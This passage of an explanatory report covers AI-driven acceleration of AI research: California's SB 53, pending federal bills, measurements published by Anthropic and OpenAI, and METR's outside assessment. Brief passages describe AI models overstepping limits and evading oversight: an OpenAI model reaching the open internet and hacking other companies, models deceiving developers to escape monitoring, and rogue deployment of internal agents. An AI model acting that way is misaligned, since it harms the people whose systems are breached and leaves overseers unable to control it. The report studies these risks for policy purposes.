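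A company whose AI tripled the speed of its research would therefore have no duty to report the tripling. It might mention the speedup in a risk assessment, but only if it thought the speedup contributed to one of these dangers. Even then, the public would not see the summary, because the law exempts it from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish these assessments. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed the assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

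Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But several kinds of incident count only if people are harmed. Loss of control of a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without causing an injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to produce such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

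In 2026, an OpenAI model in internal use reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this, according to Fist and colleagues. Starting in January 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. SB 53 does not require a similar public summary of the internal-use assessments.

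SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives companies a reason to be careful in their safety reports. The ban doesn't obviously cover a company's claim to investors that AI has made its research four times as fast, although other laws might.

#### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an acceleration that the company has not reported. CSET observed that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and rapid automated research may be legal. SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem.

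The new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but that does not help much if there is no violation. A research engineer alarmed by a tenfold speedup might lack protection, and even a safety specialist would need reasonable cause to believe that it created a specific danger. The section also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist.

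According to Fist and colleagues, a federal bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would better protect people who report lawbreaking, security flaws in AI systems, or threats to national security, public health or public safety. It had not become law when they wrote in August 2026. Its broader list of dangers might help the engineer, but she would still have to connect the speedup to one of them.

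### The bills in Congress

Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would add to the duties on internal use. The table compares them with California's law.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | California law | Federal bill | Federal bill |
| Regular reports on internal use | Risk summaries, usually every three months | Risk summaries, usually every three months | None |
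| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Outside audits | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Research speedup | No direct duty | No direct duty | A model's unprompted ability to accelerate AI R&D |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the broader of the two. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, and its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It resembles SB 53 but defines incidents more widely. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably cover an episode like OpenAI's.

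It would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The biggest companies would need a licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether their safety measures were adequate, including those for internal use. SB 315, an Illinois bill that had already passed the state legislature, also requires independent audits, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted in June.

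These auditors would see far more than the public. They could examine unredacted records and interview staff, so they might well come across evidence of a research speedup. But their job would be to assess catastrophic risk and compliance, and the audit provisions don't require them to measure the pace of research.

The bill would also connect reporting to restrictions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and the company could challenge it in court. Fast-takeoff analysts have an obvious reason to want this power. Slow-diffusion analysts may worry that officials will use it too readily, though the limits are fairly strict and a fast research program alone would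 not trigger it.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, according to the same summary. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois measures as targets and lists no section on whistleblowers.

To keep the FRONTIER Act from becoming outdated, the bill's drafters let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold that determines which models it covers, but not lower it. If automated research made training much more efficient, a company might build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Congress would have to change the law to cover it. California's approach is more flexible on paper because a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but legislators still have to adopt them.

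The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) comes closest to addressing research speed. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. A developer would have seven days to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", could "materially accelerate or automate" the research or development of advanced AI. The duty would apply only if the developer knew or reasonably believed that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

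This would give the government an early warning that no other American measure discussed here provides. But a company's researchers normally prompt their models, and the company could argue that even a very large speedup from prompted work did not count. The bill also doesn't say how much acceleration is material. Companies would report an ability when they discovered it and update the report as they learned more, instead of reporting measurements regularly. A reader could therefore learn that a model was able to accelerate research without learning whether research had accelerated.

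The bill does address the worry about candor. Governments could not use a report to regulate the company that filed it or to bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. They could still use the information to respond to a danger, and could act on evidence obtained elsewhere. Company lawyers would have less reason to hold back, and a slow-diffusion analyst would have less reason to fear that each warning would lead to new restrictions. The drawback is that reports would be exempt from public disclosure. They would go to the Commerce Department, which would have to inform congressional leaders.

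Neither bill had got far by September. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*), and Moran's bill had been referred to the same committee in June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

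## May to November 2026: what companies and an outside assessor reported

US law did not require AI companies to report how much AI was speeding up their research, but Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on it during 2026. Anthropic also let METR, the nonprofit that had surveyed forecasters the year before, study its internal records for eleven weeks. Most of the companies' own figures measure how much AI they use or how much their staff produce, and few measure how fast the models are improving. It takes some work to infer the rate of improvement from figures on use or output.

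### Anthropic's code and staff survey

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that in May 2026 its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counted only lines that reached production and that its records could attribute to Claude. Its leaders had quoted a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. The 80% is probably a little low, because the records have gaps and ordinary software tools generated some of the remaining lines. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it will soon be of little use for tracking further change.

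The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so Claude did not save the company four years of labor. The extra code also gave other people more work, and human review became a new bottleneck.

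Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, concluded that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). A simple model shows why the answer might be that high. Suppose code and all other work matter equally to research, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Eight times the code, with everything else unchanged, then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would to do the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output doubles.

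Kwa assumed that the lines of code were as good and as concise as before 2025. Anthropic's staff did not fully agree about this, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May. Kwa also noted that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion, and that Claude had checked the math but no second person had.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Ryan Greenblatt was more skeptical in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He pointed out that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything,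 including thinking and meetings, which he considered very unlikely.

People may also report how much faster they work when the important question is how much more valuable their work is. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both answers can be right, as the 800 fixes illustrate.

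Anthropic also tested its models' research judgment, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models only what had happened before the detour and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

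In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents did much better than those in the CRUX study, whose papers the graders rejected, probably partly because they had a score to maximize, while the CRUX agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

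### The August risk report

Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on its models, with a section on automated R&D. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that section of the February report and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and offered too few answer choices, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D, mainly because of evidence from outside the report.

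The next report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. Anthropic now wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of its production code and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before. One reason, the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of these reports, was now grateful for them and credited the company with revealing a lot of information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

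Outsiders could learn little from "not yet twice as fast", since it covers any speedup from negligible to 1.99 times. METR later disclosed that the private version of the report was more specific.

### OpenAI's September report

On September 6, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

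By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI divided its coding agents' total running hours by a standard eight-hour day and compared the result with its researchers' working days. Until June, the agents had run for fewer hours than the researchers worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

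Researchers were writing code faster, and those who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents. It also sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Every kind had grown since January, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

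OpenAI's more unusual evidence came from an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. The number of new questions fell as researchers started asking agents instead, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Staff would find it hard to exaggerate this evidence, since nobody posts fewer questions to look productive, but it shows only that agents had relieved one bottleneck.

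OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded by having an AI classifier read the work sessions and judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The rates also exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

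OpenAI also disclosed how its own safety restrictions had affected its research, which is close to the sensitive information about compute that Chan and colleagues wanted. On August 7, it restricted work on Astra, a new model, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models. But researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The Astra figure alone would therefore greatly overstate how much the restriction slowed OpenAI down, while the total would barely show the restriction at all.

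OpenAI warned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with these measurements. It counted anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. Even so, it considered the measurements consistent with its staff's impression that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. It also argued that the law should require OpenAI and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

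### OpenAI's November report

A second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on November 18. OpenAI estimated that in October, agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

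A success rate does not directly measure the time saved, because someone has to explain each task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. Explaining it to an agent and checking the work takes 45 minutes, and if the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task by hand. These times are invented, but the success rates in the table are OpenAI's.

| Success rate | Where OpenAI reported it | Average time per task | Speedup |
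|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 3.06 hours | 0.98 |
| 25% | Code that runs finished models | 3 hours | 1 |
| 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 2.37 hours | 1.27 |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 1.38 hours | 2.17 |

At a 46% success rate, for instance, the researcher always spends 0.75 hours explaining and checking and has a 54% chance of spending another three hours, for an average of 0.75 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.37 hours. The agents would have wasted a little of the researcher's time in March and saved about a fifth of it in October. They would still save none on the code that runs finished models. In practice, researchers can give agents the tasks most likely to succeed, do something else while they wait, and step in with advice halfway through. So agents are probably more useful than the table suggests, but a doubled success rate could mean a small gain or a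 very large one.

### Why agent hours are not research speed

An hour of an agent's time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays don't show that each researcher gained the equivalent of three colleagues. An agent may write in ten minutes what a programmer would write in a day, or spend all night repeating the same mistake. A researcher might also have four agents try different solutions to one problem and keep only the best. Spending is a flawed measure too, because it could quadruple if researchers switched to a more expensive model or stopped economizing.

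Counts of lines of code and experiments are closer to research because they measure what researchers produce. But they don't measure the planning and judgment that partial automation leaves to people, so ten quick experiments that test bad ideas would raise the count and might add nothing to the next model.

A direct measure of progress would therefore be whether the models are improving faster than before. This was METR's main approach at Anthropic.

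### METR at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with a total effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its AI, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

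METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, and data on staff numbers and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it depended on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

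One useful record was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it did. *AI 2027* had predicted that the public would fall behind because it lacked this information.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the earlier rate, which METR measured between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified when it is clear what the model should do and whether it has succeeded. The staff were very uncertain, and said that a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

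#### The capability index

The main public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. The index therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. It can compare two models that took different tests if other models took both sets, because those models' scores show which set was harder.

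METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in a single year.

The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the uncertainty about how to do the analysis, including which models to use. For example, METR had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. If one model solves 60% of a set of problems and its successor solves 80%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the problems that only the successor solved are. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

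The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Both 1.1 and 1.4 lie outside the 95% interval, so 1.5 is not a reliable floor.

It was also unclear whether the change would last. Anthropic had gone through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. Mowshowitz explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and then returned to its usual pace. The scores of the newer, unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that argument, which makes a lasting change look more likely. Those scores also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of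 Anthropic's earlier documents.

The index alone gives fairly weak support for a figure of about two. METR was more confident than the public numbers justify because it had seen other evidence, most of which it could not publish.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Models might improve faster because a company hires more researchers or buys more chips. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, and called this judgment substantially uncertain.

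It reached this conclusion partly by elimination, confidently ruling out faster growth in training compute. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration that continued a year later.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup to credit to AI. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

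METR also looked at informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. None of this is enough to derive the 80% figure, and Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for it. Ajeya Cotra had joined METR since her conversation with Narayanan, but she did not work on the assessment or see the private version.

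Karthik Tadepalli raised a serious objection later that month. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a company whose staff suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to provide it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli used a model in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Here labor includes work by both people and AI. Tripling labor and compute together triples progress, but tripling labor alone raises it by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. Much of the gain therefore depends on the additional compute. Tadepalli concluded that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once R&D compute grows along with the help from AI.

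This is a good reason to doubt the 80%, although Tadepalli argued from Anthropic's incentives. METR may have allowed for experiments in the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but readers can't tell. The two figures could also measure slightly different things. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had given its researchers more to test, without AI it would have had neither the extra labor nor the extra compute. An estimate of what AI changed might therefore include both, but working out whether limiting compute would slow research requires separating them.

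#### From faster progress to a research speedup

METR's figure of two compares Anthropic's current pace of progress with its earlier pace, while a research speedup, as used so far, compares a company's pace with what it would be without AI. One can be roughly converted to the other. If the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then Anthropic's pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The table repeats this calculation for the range that METR would not have found surprising, and for a lower estimate of AI's share of the increase.

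| Current pace compared with the earlier rate | Speedup if AI caused 80% of the increase | Speedup if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

These numbers may be a little low because AI was already helping somewhat during the earlier period. In the table, uncertainty about AI's share matters nearly as much as uncertainty about the pace.

Progress in a model's overall abilities also comes partly from training compute, which AI researchers do not directly speed up. If growing compute and better software each contributed half of the earlier progress, software progress must triple to double the total without faster growth in compute (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra estimated that doubling the overall pace requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She then used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's role.

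She then assumed that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally to software progress. If experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research moves faster, so she guessed that researchers by then needed to be about 10 times as productive as without AI. This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

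Her calculation explains how researchers could feel 12 times faster while the models improve only twice as fast, but it does not confirm that the researchers are 12 times faster. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly increased its compute for experiments, a much smaller gain in labor would be enough to double the pace of improvement, and the calculation's close match with the polls may be a coincidence.

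### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers when a conclusion depended significantly on redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

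The redactions cover the reasoning behind the 80% and METR's analysis of bottlenecks, two of the subjects that matter most to the dispute between the two forecasts. Mowshowitz regretted losing the bottleneck analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Slow-diffusion analysts expect bottlenecks to limit the pace, so they have good reason to ask how METR looked for them, but the public version doesn't fully explain this.

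Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This worry is reasonable whether takeoff is slow or fast, because a detailed account of which research tasks AI does well, and how to get it to do them, would help any competitor. Fast-takeoff analysts in particular may not want every company to learn how to accelerate. But Anthropic chose what to remove, and the public cannot judge whether it removed more than necessary.

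The assessment is still quite useful as a warning, because METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic did not pay METR and largely accepted a conclusion that could invite regulation. It is much weaker as evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Someone with different expectations might have read the same records differently.

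Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should ask to see the unredacted assessment and subpoena Anthropic if necessary. That would at least let a second group check the reasoning without revealing it to competitors, although the group would need technical help to understand it.

### The early-warning threshold

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

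Anthropic sets such thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages risks as its models improve. Cotra summarized the conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at double the best pace sustained before AI gave researchers much help. The second is that the speedup plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

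This is why it mattered whether the August report put the speedup above or below two. The public version said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. Brinsa reported that METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

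The public statement was true on Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. An outsider reading it in August could easily have assumed a speedup of 1.3. METR found the omission by comparing the two versions; the public one alone would not have revealed it. This is probably the clearest benefit of outside access in this episode, and it did not require METR to reveal any research methods. But the correction came sixteen weeks after July 15. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

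In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already met it. The assessment does not quite settle this, because METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025, so its fastest earlier rate may have been higher than METR's average, which would make the multiple lower. The second condition is easier to meet because it requires only that AI is a plausible cause, so even Tadepalli's lower share might be enough.

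### Google and Meta

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier, broader pilot that METR ran with Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic from February 16 to March 16, 2026. The pilot examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might begin to operate without permission, a danger METR calls rogue deployment. It therefore does not show whether AI was speeding up research at Google or Meta as much as at Anthropic.

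The four companies also redacted much less. Apart from exceptions METR noted in the text, they withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject. A company can describe how it monitors its agents without helping competitors much, but the evidence that best explains why its research is getting faster may also be what competitors would most like to copy.

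## Late 2026: how each side reads the evidence and what would change its view

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project announced that it now expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. The same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan launched the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They expected AI to keep improving quickly, but thought that how soon society felt the effects would depend more on the speed of human and organizational change. METR's assessment was the best evidence yet from inside an AI company. It led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast by about a year, but Kapoor and colleagues seem not to have changed theirs.

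### What moved the fast-takeoff forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. By November, all of them thought it likely in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

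The group had moved its dates both earlier and later during the year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, newer data had raised that figure to about 75%.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts for automated coding earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kokotajlo also cut the length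 of the tasks on which he required AI to succeed 80% of the time, from three years of a person's work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This cut was a personal judgment, and someone less impressed by the model could have kept the requirement at three years.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some confidence in time horizons. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to use the speedup that AI gives software engineers at AI companies. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast has gained 0.5. If that gain keeps doubling at regular intervals, the engineer will work twice as fast, then three times, then five times. This method requires companies to report the speedup regularly and measure it the same way each time.

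The November change came mainly from METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues converted its figures into a speedup of 1.7 due to AI, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then extended the trend in several ways. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November, and a later date when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic alone, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

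The result was also unlikely under their own model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4%. The group took this to mean that the model was wrong and looked for the mistake, but did not reach a firm answer. The measurement might be wrong instead. METR would not have been surprised if the pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, and the low probability the model assigned to 1.7 is some reason to suspect that the true figure lies toward the bottom of METR's range. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that the modeling might contain errors.

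### Other reactions

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly, and was surprised that so many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders who believed the system card could therefore have predicted part of this.

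The technology writer Ramez Naam had made the skeptical case in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself, and that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings are evidence against the claim about acceleration, at least at Anthropic. They bear much less on the strength of the loop, because progress can double once, with help from more computing power, without each further doubling getting easier. Naam allowed that he could be wrong and, like nearly everyone else in this dispute, asked for better data.

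### Why a speedup of about two fits both views

Amdahl's formula, which gives the maximum speedup from automating part of a job, helps explain why the two sides could disagree so much about one number. Suppose AI had made research 1.9 times as fast, so that a project that used to take 100 hours now took about 53. Even if AI did its part instantly, it must have taken over the work that filled the other 47 hours, so the smallest share that could produce this speedup is 1 − 1/1.9, or about 47%. A fourfold speedup would cut the project to 25 hours, so AI would need to have taken over at least 75% of the work.

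The shares are higher if AI takes some time to do its part. The last column shows the shares if AI works ten times as fast as people did.

| Research speedup | Smallest share automated, if AI is instant | Share automated, if AI is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 26% |
| 1.9 | 47% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% |
| 4 | 75% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 100% |

A slow-diffusion analyst can easily accept a speedup of 1.9. On that reading, AI has taken over about half of the work, mostly coding and routine monitoring, and research will never go much more than twice as fast if the other half still needs people. A fast-takeoff analyst expects AI to take over the other half eventually. A fourfold speedup would be harder for the slow-diffusion side to explain, because it would mean AI had taken over about three quarters of the work, probably including some of the choosing and interpreting of experiments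 that this side expects people to keep doing.

However, METR measured how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising, not research speed. Converting one to the other could push the estimated share of automated work up or down. If software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, as Cotra estimated, AI has taken over at least 60% to 67% of software research. If AI caused only half of the increase in pace, the speedup is about 1.3 and the minimum share is roughly a quarter.

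Progress on benchmarks can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three of four measures, progress was roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models. They appeared in 2024, when AI was doing far less of the research, so a new way of training and running models can apparently double the pace by itself. The arrival of reasoning models is a poor explanation for the rise after October 2025, because METR's comparison period began in March 2024 and already includes much of that change, but another advance of the same kind could still have contributed.

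The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth showed none, and it gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggested that companies had not trained their models for such conditions. Slow-diffusion analysts similarly argue that most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the tasks companies find easiest to train on.

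### What the slow-diffusion side has said would change its view

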